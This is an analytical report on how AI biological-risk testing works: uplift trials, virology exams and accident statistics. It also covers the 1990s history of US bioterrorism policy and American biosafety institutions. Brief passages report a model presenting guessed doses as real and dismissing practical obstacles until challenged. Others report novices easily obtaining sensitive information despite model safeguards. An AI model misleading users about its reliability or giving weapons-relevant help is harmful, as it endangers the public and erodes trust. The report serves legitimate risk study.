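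Anthropic ran a test like this on Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure, and found that nobody had written a protocol that would have worked. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of these failures. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the 10 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

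The choice of comparison group can change a test's result. The AI developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, another company's model, to learn how much releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. Such a comparison can look reassuring even if both models are dangerous. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small, the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

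### What the tests have found

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures troubleshooting. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, even though they could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them in early 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from the second half of 2026, scored 58%. The company's threshold for this test is the experts' average, which its models passed some time ago, so the test can no longer help rule out danger.

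An exam like this tests the model alone, and a novice might not know what to ask it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, the novices were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better on their own, so the novices were probably not using them as effectively as they could have. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

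Anthropic's own planning trials are closer to the threat it worries about. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some of them could use a version of Claude without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the group had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, a comparison of such studies, lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. This is good evidence that a measurement from even a very small trial can influence policy.

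Laboratory trials have given weaker results. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the much larger trial mentioned earlier, with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus, and received goals but no instructions.

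Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

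So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Newer AI systems may also depend less on the user's manual lab skills. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models already match or exceed human experts on them. In the same study, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA.

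### What the scores leave out

Peppin and colleagues found that studies of chatbots had mostly measured planning, which is only one step towards an attack, and they knew of none that linked better information to success at the later steps. They concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion relied partly on two trials, with 45 and 100 participants, that found no significant advantage over the internet, but newer trials have found large advantages for planning. Their criticism of the tests has held up better, because even Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and had its participants do each step as a separate exercise.

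A large effect in a test may therefore mean a much smaller change in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future version of the Active Site trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The research group Epoch AI judged that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions, because the tests made the danger plausible.

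Misuse tests also reveal little about the risk of accidents, even when they turn up relevant evidence. Experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 found that it made scaling errors of roughly a factor of ten and presented guessed doses as real figures. Until challenged, it also told users that practical obstacles were not a problem. Users who knew how to question its advice caught more of these errors. Anthropic lists poor technical calibration and mistakes that take expertise to catch among its reasons for thinking that the model could not replace a scarce weapons specialist. These faults can make a model look safer in a misuse test, but they could also lead to an infection when an honest beginner works with a dangerous microbe.

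### What accident records contain

Anyone checking whether AI was causing laboratory accidents would probably start with existing records. Some of the best American records concern select agents. Registered laboratories must report thefts, losses and releases, and releases include worker exposures as well as escapes from containment. In a 2012 analysis, Henkel, Miller and Weyant counted 727 of these reports from 2004 to 2010, which included only 11 laboratory-acquired infections.

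The records leave out work with unlisted organisms, and they depend on people noticing and reporting what went wrong. A technician may not realise that a glove has torn, may mistake an infection for ordinary flu, or may keep quiet for fear of losing a job. So a laboratory may report many releases because it is careless or because its staff are honest about accidents.

Worldwide figures are even less complete. A review in *The Lancet Microbe* (Blacksell et al., 2024) found reports of 309 people with laboratory-acquired infections and 16 pathogen escapes between 2000 and 2021. It could include only published accidents, and most laboratories have little reason to publish theirs.

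Neither source can give a rate of accidents per experiment, because nobody counted the experiments. If reported accidents rise from 20 to 30 a year while laboratories double their work, the risk per experiment falls by a quarter, but an observer without a count of experiments would see only the increase in accidents. Both sources also end before chatbots became common in laboratories, so they offer at best a baseline for studying the effect of AI.

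### How large an accident trial would have to be

A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give AI to a random half of a group of laboratories and count accidents in both halves. But serious accidents are rare, so the trial would have to be enormous.

Suppose that a laboratory without AI has one infection every 100 years on average and that AI raises the rate by 50%. Suppose also that laboratories report every infection, that infections happen independently of each other, and that all laboratories have the same underlying risk. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the increase and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, which are conventional choices. If *r* is the number of accidents per laboratory per year without AI, a standard formula gives the size of each group:

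laboratory-years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r* + 1.5*r*) ÷ (0.5*r*)² ≈ 78 ÷ *r*

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the accepted chances of a false alarm and of a missed effect. With *r* at 0.01, each group needs about 7,800 laboratory-years, or roughly 15,700 for both groups. A trial with 500 laboratories would take 31 years, with about 78 infections expected without AI and 118 with it. The assumed rate may be too high, since the 11 select agent infections occurred over seven years in a few hundred registered institutions, some with several laboratories.

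More common events need much smaller trials. The rates in this table are assumptions chosen to show the effect.

| Event | Assumed rate without AI | Laboratory-years needed in total | Time with 500 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe infection | 1 per 1,000 laboratory-years | 157,000 | 314 years |
| Any infection | 1 per 100 laboratory-years | 15,700 | 31 years |
| Exposure or serious spill | 1 a year | 157 | 4 months |
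| Broken safety rule | 10 a year | 16 | Under 2 weeks |

Real trials would need to be larger. If laboratories reported only half of their accidents, the trial would need twice as many laboratory-years. If some laboratories were far more careless than others, it would need even more. A larger trial would not help if AI changed how often people reported accidents, for example by making the forms easier to fill in.

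Developers can also run a misuse test before they release a model, but they can count infections in ordinary laboratories only once people are using it. The model would be obsolete by the end of a 31-year trial.

### Whether accidents could have better tests

Because attacks are even rarer than laboratory infections, misuse testers count something common instead of attacks, such as correct answers or completed tasks, and assume that it has some connection with the danger. Researchers could study accidents in the same way.

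| Kind of test | Misuse | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Exam for the model | Virology Capabilities Test | LabSafety Bench |
| People plan with and without AI | Anthropic's weapons acquisition trial | A similar trial could ask people to write a safety plan for an experiment |
| People do laboratory work with and without AI | Active Site's trial | A similar trial could count spills and broken safety rules |
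| Harm in the real world | Attacks, which are very rare | Infections and escapes, which are rare and under-reported |

Zhou and colleagues used LabSafety Bench to find gaps in the safety knowledge of 19 models, which shows that an exam about accidents is feasible. But developers do not seem to test new models on laboratory safety routinely. The biological tests that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 include the Virology Capabilities Test but no exam on laboratory safety. LabSafety Bench also lacks an agreed threshold. The threshold could be the average score of professional biosafety officers, since Anthropic uses the average score of virologists in much the same way.

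The Active Site trial could have measured unsafe behaviour directly, because its participants were beginners in a working laboratory and half of them were taking advice from AI. But the outcomes that Hong and colleagues chose in advance covered only whether people succeeded and how long they took, not spills, exposures or broken safety rules.

The trial was probably large enough for such a count. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so together they spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, or 11 years of full-time work. If each novice broke a safety rule twice a month when working full-time, detecting a 50% increase would take about six and a half years of work in total, by the formula above. A few very careless people could still make the result less clear, and someone would have had to watch the participants or review video of them. Researchers would also have to show that people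 who break more rules have more infections. Misuse tests have a similar weakness, since nobody knows how much a better score on a virology task increases the chance of an attack.

Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. METR (2026), in a post about lessons from the Active Site trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology exam. Staff were harder to find than money, and the trial took a team of four more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another AI model to a trial is fairly easy. Adding a count of spills would probably be cheap compared with running a separate trial.

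The interests of the people who commission and design the tests probably matter more. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, helped to fund the Active Site trial. The trial tested whether AI gives novices dangerous skills, a risk that developers' thresholds already covered. Peppin and colleagues found that AI safety researchers and specialists in managing biological risks rarely cite each other's work. Their review defines biological risk broadly enough to include accidents, but it examines only two ways that AI might add to the risk, both involving attackers, because policymakers discussed these most.

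Developers do not always test for misuse risks, even when they can. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had run one on GPT-4 in 2024, so the list presumably covered only more recent work. But several companies were releasing powerful models without such a trial, even after Anthropic had shown that a small one was possible.

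More funding would not remove all of the difficulty of testing for accidents. GovAI worries mainly that AI will lead laboratories to do more work, and riskier work, over several years. A trial that gives every participant the same tasks and hours cannot detect that change. Researchers would need records from ordinary laboratories of their accidents and how much work they do. GovAI's proposed near-miss registry might begin to supply these.

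Misuse trials are also too slow for developers' schedules. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each model released in between. Trials that counted unsafe acts could follow the same timetable. METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

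Anthropic added safeguards against misuse without waiting for proof that its models made attacks more likely. It put stricter safeguards on Opus 4 before the Active Site trial began, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It has continued to apply such safeguards to its most capable models, although the trial found no significant effect on the main outcome. The lack of similar proof about accidents is therefore a weak reason to ignore them.

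## How bioterrorism became the main concern in 1990s Washington

Test results can't fully explain the focus on misuse, and part of the reason may predate the AI industry. In the 1990s, American officials came to see bioterrorism as a leading biological danger, and the people who later wrote AI policy may simply have adopted that view.

*Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), by a historian of science, is the most detailed history of the change. It draws on government documents, memoirs, press coverage and interviews with nine people who helped to shape the policy. Wright sides with the sceptics and calls the view that prevailed "alarmism". She was writing soon after the United States invaded Iraq and failed to find the weapons it expected, when official warnings looked especially weak. But most of the events she describes are on the public record, so readers can accept her chronology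 without sharing her judgement of the threat.

### From Soviet weapons to terrorists

During the 1980s, the US government worried mostly about Soviet biological weapons. As the Cold War ended, Senator Sam Nunn spoke of a "threat blank", and hostile smaller states, above all Iraq, soon filled it. Terrorism was a much lower concern. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at RAND, summed up the common view early in Bill Clinton's presidency: "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead."

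Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who advised the Pentagon, Congress and the National Academy of Sciences, pressed officials from 1990 to prepare for biological attacks on American civilians. A 1993 congressional study on which he advised estimated that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax on a clear, calm night could kill between one and three million people, a figure that people repeated for years. The study was almost entirely about states, but a terrorism analyst later cited it in a medical journal to show what terrorists could do.

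Officials paid little attention to bioterrorism until March 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. Investigators then discovered that the cult had also tried to spread anthrax. Paul Pillar, who worked at the CIA's counterterrorism centre, recalled that interest in chemical and biological terrorism "just ballooned after the attack".

In June 1995 the administration issued Presidential Decision Directive 39 (PDD-39), a secret order on counterterrorism. Richard Clarke, the White House official who drafted it with his staff, added a clause that gave the highest priority to stopping terrorists from using nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and to responding if they did. Clarke recalled that nobody objected, although some colleagues found the wording odd because terrorists mainly used bombs and guns. The order also brought health officials into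 counterterrorism by making the Public Health Service responsible for planning the medical response to a major attack.

The next month, about 400 officials attended a seminar on chemical and biological terrorism. William Patrick, who had developed biological weapons for the United States before President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, told them that the question was "not if terrorists will use biological warfare, but when and where". A Senate staff report used nearly the same words in 1996, and so did a state health official on television and a federal disease expert before Congress in 1998. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* reports that Defense Secretary William Cohen made the same claim in 1999.

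Repetition made the claim sound settled, but officials had done little to find out whether it was true. Nunn, whose staff wrote the 1996 report, had asked officials how well the government could cope with an attack, not how likely one was.

### Plague by mail order

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a company that supplies microbes to laboratories. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts the case from inside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Harris used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The supplier sent the vials four days after he phoned in the order. By then, Harris had called to complain about the wait, and what he said about his planned experiments had made the staff suspicious.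 Police found the vials, still sealed, in the glove compartment of his car. No law had barred him from acquiring plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

Congress responded with Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which Clinton signed in April 1996. It required the health department to list agents that could severely threaten public health and to regulate their transfer, which is how the select agent list began. Morse and Frank Young, a senior health official who shared Lederberg's fears, chaired the committee that designed the scheme. The criteria for listing an agent were its effect on health, how contagious it was, and whether vaccines or treatments existed, all of which matter just as much in an accidental release.

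The rules took effect in April 1997 and dealt more with accidents than their origin suggests. Laboratories that sent or received a listed agent had to register, train their staff, have proper containment and follow the standard biosafety manual. The Federal Select Agent Program (2023), which now runs the scheme, describes the requirements before 2003 as concerning biosafety, training and emergency response. Most of the security measures came later. Fear of terrorists had therefore produced one of the few binding American rules on laboratory safety, which is evidence against the view that the 1990s taught officials to ignore accidents.

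Some of those who promoted concern about bioterrorism had earlier opposed regulating genetic engineering. Wright notes that Lederberg opposed controls when scientists were debating its hazards in the 1970s, and that Young worked against legislation.

### A bag of sugar, a novel and a budget

Funding came more slowly. John Sopko, an aide to Nunn, recalled that "we could hardly get a dime for domestic preparedness", and in 1996 Congress approved only $42.6 million for it.

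Publicity helped to change this. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. He did not mention how hard the anthrax would be to produce and spread. The same month, Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller in which a mad scientist infects New York with a virus made partly from smallpox. Craig Venter, a pioneer of genome sequencing, recommended it to Clinton a few weeks later. Clinton read it, was alarmed, and began asking officials what they thought. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, answered that the plot was "theoretically plausible".

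Clarke remembered Clinton talking incessantly in 1995 about a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and PDD-39 came out more than two years before the novel. The Foreign Policy Research Institute dates the administration's alarm from the book's arrival on Clinton's reading list, but the book probably did more to turn an existing worry towards engineered viruses than to create a new one.

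In February 1998 ABC broadcast an hour-long programme on germ warfare with Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet Biopreparat. Although the programme was about attacks, it also covered the accidental anthrax leak of 1979 in Sverdlovsk, where its presenter had travelled.

In March, Clarke ran a secret exercise for about 40 senior officials in which a fictional virus spread through California and the Southwest. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had told him to frighten the Cabinet into caring. The exercise showed that departments had little idea who would do what, but it did not test whether terrorists could make such a virus.

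On 10 April 1998 Clinton met seven experts. Three of them, Lederberg, Young and Venter, had largely chosen the group. The experts told Clinton that his fears were justified, and afterwards they proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years. They also recommended research on engineered pathogens that nobody was known to have made into weapons, while noting that federal controls on genetic engineering did not allow it. In this advice, at least, they gave more weight to the fear of an attack than to a precaution against accidents.

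Wright reports that six of the seven later benefited from the biodefence boom, as members or advisers of companies that won contracts. That is a good reason to treat their advice with caution. But Lederberg had been warning about biological weapons in the hands of small states and insurgents since around 1970, long before the biodefence market existed.

Lederberg also made the very effective political argument that the money would do good even if no attack came, because better surveillance, vaccines and drugs would also help against natural epidemics. They would help just as much against an accidental outbreak, but in Wright's account the advocates talked about natural epidemics and terrorism and hardly ever about laboratory accidents. A commentary in War on the Rocks now questions whether one system can still protect against both natural disease and deliberate attacks, because attackers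 could use computers to design agents that evade defences built for natural disease.

Congress came to support spending on bioterrorism preparedness in 1998. The health department's bioterrorism budget rose from $15.9 million in fiscal year 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999 and $278 million in 2000. In January 1999, President Clinton asked for $10 billion for counterterrorism, including $1.4 billion for protection against chemical and biological attacks, according to Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*.

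### The sceptics and the record

The sceptics thought bioterrorism less urgent than the bombs that terrorists were actually using, though they did not rule it out. Jenkins argued in April 1999 that officials were starting from the weaknesses of American society, which are endless, and then imagining enemies who would exploit them in the worst possible way. He said the result could become "a fact-free scaffold of anxieties and arguments". Pillar complained that emergency exercises always involved a chemical or biological attack and never a conventional one. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the government was spending heavily without a sound assessment of the threat.

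Lederberg thought the Aum Shinrikyo cult had broken a barrier and that others would follow. But Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, pointed out that Aum's biological attacks had failed even though it had enormous sums of money and trained scientists.

The historical record mostly supported the sceptics. Wright reports a count of 269 claimed uses of biological agents worldwide in the twentieth century. Of these, 82 were crimes with personal motives, and 113 were hard to classify but mostly hoaxes. Only 27 were substantiated cases in which a terrorist group possessed, sought, threatened to use or showed interest in a biological agent. Five of the 27 involved use or attempted use, and only one of those is known to have harmed anyone. In that case, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella in 1984, and nobody died.

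The cases come from the work of Seth Carus, a researcher at the National Defense University who was only partly a sceptic. He told the Senate in 1998 that the country needed to be better prepared, and in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001) he called the subject "poorly understood". The count also depends on which incidents are labelled bioterrorism. In *The Drama of Bioterror*, Gittinger (2014) found that the Oregon outbreak was little known nationally until biodefence experts in the 1990s redefined it as the first bioterrorist attack on American soil.

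The warnings may have encouraged some of the behaviour they described. According to *Toxic Terror*, the FBI recorded one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998. Tucker's *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* reports that the bureau used to investigate about a dozen cases a year involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but opened 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998. These increases coincided with the publicity, but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

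A letter from April 1999 is more direct evidence that talk of bioterrorism may have helped create the danger. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. A reporter found the letter on a computer in Kabul in 2001. Wright thought that al-Qaeda's interest had not gone much beyond talk, but the danger was real by then, as American forces found signs in Afghanistan of an early programme to turn anthrax into a weapon.

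Defenders of the new policy replied that the short record of bioterrorism was weak evidence about new capabilities. At a conference in February 1999, Lederberg argued that terrorists had been limited by their experience and motives, which were both changing, rather than by a lack of capability. An expert panel that included him called it a "grave mistake" to assume that terrorists would not turn to biotechnology.

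The argument is valid but limited. Five uses or attempts in a century show what small groups did with the tools they had, and that rate no longer applies if a new tool makes the hard steps easy. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also undermined Jenkins's belief that terrorists do not want mass death, as Wright concedes. But the hijackers used aeroplanes, which fits Pillar's worry that officials were preparing for the wrong kind of attack.

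People can argue that any new technology removes the obstacle to bioterrorism, and no number of years without an attack will count against the argument. In 1998 the new technology was genetic engineering. The argument needs separate evidence that the new tool removes the obstacle, and the advocates of the 1990s had very little. Uplift trials are an attempt to supply such evidence for AI, and despite their faults they are better evidence than those advocates offered.

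### The anthrax letters and the spending that followed

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent anthrax through the US mail, making 22 people ill and killing five of them. Both sides could claim to have predicted it. David Franz, a senior army biodefence scientist, had said on the ABC programme that there would probably be an attack within five years. Bruce Hoffman, another RAND sceptic, had said in 1999 that a small attack with huge psychological effects was more likely than mass slaughter.

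The FBI eventually focused on Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, who killed himself before any trial. Gittinger criticizes how the bureau built its case. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker had professional skills, unlike the novices in many AI threat models.

The investigation exposed a gap in the select agent rules. Morse recounts that the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain used in the letters, but the list was probably incomplete because only laboratories that had sent or received the agent since April 1997 had to register. The Patriot Act of October 2001 barred certain people from handling select agents, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious crime. In June 2002, Congress closed the registration gap with a law that required every laboratory possessing a listed agent to register. The law also added background checks and security measures. The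 list of select agents grew from 46 in 1996 to 79 by 2008. *Trimming tiers* describes how officials later cut it to 66 and singled out the most dangerous.

Congress created the Federal Select Agent Program because someone had tried to obtain plague bacteria, but the reports it now receives are mainly of accidents. The programme says that registered laboratories have had no confirmed thefts since 2003, which may well show that the security measures work. The laboratories have reported almost 3,600 releases, of which the programme counts only three that made a worker ill. Henkel and colleagues found more infections than that in the reports for 2004 to 2010 alone, so the programme is presumably using a narrower definition.

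Spending grew much faster than it had under Clinton. Wright puts total civilian biodefence spending at $14.5 billion up to fiscal year 2004. Gittinger cites a later estimate by Lisa Keränen, who studies the rhetoric of biosecurity, that about $40 billion had been spent in response to bioterrorism. In 2005 more than 700 biologists protested that the money was drawing research away from ordinary public health, the opposite of what Lederberg had promised.

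Keränen objected instead that much of the money paid for research that was itself dangerous. If she is right, a policy meant to prevent attacks also put more people at risk of accidentally infecting themselves. The select agent figures support this only weakly. The number of people approved to handle the agents rose from 7,636 in 2003–04 to 8,516 in 2023, while the number of registered institutions fell by more than half. But these figures begin after the expansion was under way.

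### What carried over to AI

Some links between this history and AI policy are easy to document. The 1999 budget included $1 million for a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University, now called the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Close to a thousand people came to its opening conference. In 1998, a group at Harvard's Belfer Center called terrorists with weapons of mass destruction the "Achilles heel" of American defence. The Belfer Center now warns that AI makes biological weapons easier to develop.

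At least one person, Philip Zelikow, wrote about these threats in both periods. He helped write the 1998 essay "Catastrophic Terrorism", which warned that an act of catastrophic terrorism "could happen next month". He is also the lead author of *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024). The Hoover Institution, which published that report, describes its subject as the future weaponisation of AI by "bad actors". Zelikow's co-authors on the report include Jason Matheny, who runs RAND.

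These institutions did not necessarily pass on a particular view of the danger. The Johns Hopkins centre was founded because of fears of bioterrorism, yet it is one of the few bodies in AI policy that also mentions accidents. Two of the leading sceptics worked at RAND in the 1990s, yet RAND now publishes some of the more alarming assessments of AI.

The 1990s concern with bioterrorism may be passed on more effectively through the questions organisations are set up to ask than through opinions. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) followed a public meeting that June called "Pandora's Prompt", and made AI the sixteenth technology on the commission's list. The commission dates from well after the Clinton years, but it belongs to the field that grew up around the fears of that period. A body set up to defend against biological threats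 will naturally ask what AI could do for an attacker.

The label CBRN, which AI companies now use in their risk thresholds, also carried over from this period. The CIA was already using it in the 1990s. A commission that Congress set up under James Gilmore, the governor of Virginia, preferred to name the four kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) because "weapons of mass destruction" exaggerated what most of them could easily do. CBRN traditionally refers to weapons, so anyone who starts from the term has to add accidents deliberately, as the European Commission did.

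Other parallels may be coincidence. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande walked into the White House in the spring of 2023 with a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if combined correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. This resembles Cohen's demonstration with the sugar, but people have probably always used props to impress officials. A Hoover Institution report (2025) warned that governments might arm proxies with biological weapons, which was also a common fear about Iraq in the 1990s. The idea may have been borrowed from that period, or it may just be a reasonable guess about how hostile governments behave.

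Few documents show whether AI developers inherited their concern about biology from 1990s Washington. Anthropic's public explanation of its concern does not cite the Clinton years. Another possible source is researchers on existential risk, such as Ord, who worry about unlikely but catastrophic events for reasons that do not depend on anything that happened in Washington. A historian would need drafts of the first safety policies, or interviews, of the kind Wright conducted, with the people who wrote them, to settle the question.

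Today's concern about lone attackers has precedents in the 1990s. *The Cobra Event* had one, and in 1996 Jenkins was already dismissing the "lunatic genius in his garage". More recently, the Washington Times (2025) quotes the Stanford researcher Drew Endy on futures in which "anyone, anywhere" gains new biological capabilities, and Righetti's model covers only lone attackers. But the serious argument in the 1990s usually assumed that amateurs would have help. Many people accepted that a few amateurs in a basement could not make a weapon of mass destruction, so advocates supposed that Iraq or unemployed Soviet scientists would supply what the amateurs lacked, as AI does in today's threat models.

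On this point, the AI argument draws more on the sceptics than on Lederberg because, like Leitenberg's, it begins with Aum's difficulty in making biological weapons.

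## Two professions: biosafety and biosecurity

Counterterrorism officials and their scientific advisers made bioterrorism a national concern in the 1990s. By then, biosafety professionals, mostly at universities and hospitals, had spent two decades trying to prevent laboratory accidents. If AI companies later took their advice on biology from the counterterrorism side, they could have come to focus on attackers without deciding that accidents mattered less.

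### Biosafety since Asilomar

Laboratory workers were catching infections long before genetic engineering. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, cites a 1976 count of 3,921 infections, about 4.4% of them fatal. But biosafety's institutions developed in response to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Many of its first users were biochemists, who had less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists did, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Scientists called for a voluntary pause on such experiments until a conference could assess the risks.

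That conference, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, dealt with accidents and adopted two principles. Researchers should consider containment when they design an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month later. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while the convention was a treaty between states.

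The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA work in 1976. Resnik recounts that the guidelines required funded institutions to set up institutional biosafety committees. Each committee needs at least five members, including two outsiders who represent the local community. Most committees also review other dangerous work, such as storing deadly pathogens, although NIH does not require it. By 1979, the CDC and NIH had also agreed on the four biosafety levels, which their joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, now describes.

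### Different work, different authority

ABSA International, originally the American Biological Safety Association, is the main professional body for the people who run this system. Its members include biosafety officers, committee members, veterinarians and regulatory specialists (ABSA International, 2026). In March 2026, its five officers worked at four universities and a children's hospital.

Under the draft of a new biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a biosafety officer inspects laboratories and containment equipment, investigates incidents, advises researchers, and reports serious problems to the biosafety committee and the institution. The officer works for the organisation whose laboratories they inspect. Research covered by the policy cannot begin without the committee's approval, but ABSA International thinks biosafety needs more support and has asked NIH for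 authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that oversee research on humans and animals.

In ABSA International's surveys, one respondent noticed that nearly all the biosafety professionals who responded to NIH's plans spoke for themselves rather than their institutions, and took this as a sign that institutional leaders were not engaged. Another wanted a law to stop managers from declaring a facility safe after their own safety officer had found a gap. Biosafety professionals often can't get professional credentials until mid-career, and at some institutions biosafety is only part of someone's job. ABSA International opposes making advanced degrees or credentials compulsory because that would keep people out of the field.

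The people who work on defending against attacks are more scattered. Those in the 1990s debate included Richard Clarke at the White House, Paul Pillar at the CIA, Brian Jenkins at RAND and William Patrick, who had developed biological weapons. Their work was to judge what an enemy might do, rehearse the response, or persuade the government to prepare. FBI agents investigate suspected attacks and can make arrests, whereas a biosafety officer usually has to persuade an employer.

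These examples may not be typical of security careers. But part of a think-tank researcher's job is to get politicians and companies to listen, whereas a biosafety officer can do excellent work that no one outside their institution hears about. When AI companies began looking for advice about biology, the security specialists were probably easier to find.

### Rules that follow a grant or a list

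American rules on dangerous biological work mostly apply to laboratories that receive federal money or hold a listed organism. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, distinguishes an advisory manual from the NIH guidelines, which come with NIH funding, and the select agent rules, which carry legal penalties. NIH now wants to widen its rules.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What they cover | How the government enforces them |
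|---|---|---|---|
| CDC and NIH manual | Nobody | A broad range of organisms | It does not |
| Current NIH guidelines | Institutions with NIH funding for this kind of research | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Conditions on funding |
| Draft NIH policy, August 2026 | Institutions with any NIH funding | Also natural organisms that cause human disease, and toxins | Conditions on funding |
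| Select agent regulations | Anyone who holds a listed agent | Listed agents and toxins | Legal penalties |

A private laboratory working on an unlisted organism can therefore fall outside these rules, though narrower worker protections may apply, such as a federal workplace standard on blood-borne pathogens. In 2024, regulators were still preparing a broader workplace rule on infectious diseases, more than a decade after starting.

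No agency is responsible for the whole system. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (Gillum, 2025) describes the usual division, in which the CDC handles human pathogens, the Department of Agriculture handles plant and animal diseases, and NIH handles research. The Scientist's *Congress admits biosafety gaps* reported that in 2007 GAO asked 12 agencies about laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels and found that none was responsible for tracking their number.

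GAO reviewed high-containment laboratories again in 2014, after safety lapses at the CDC's own laboratories, and still found nobody responsible for strategic oversight, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The number of these laboratories had grown since the 1990s because agencies built them for their own missions, with no government-wide plan. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that no single federal law enforced biosafety and biosecurity beyond the select agent programme, according to Legis1 (2026).

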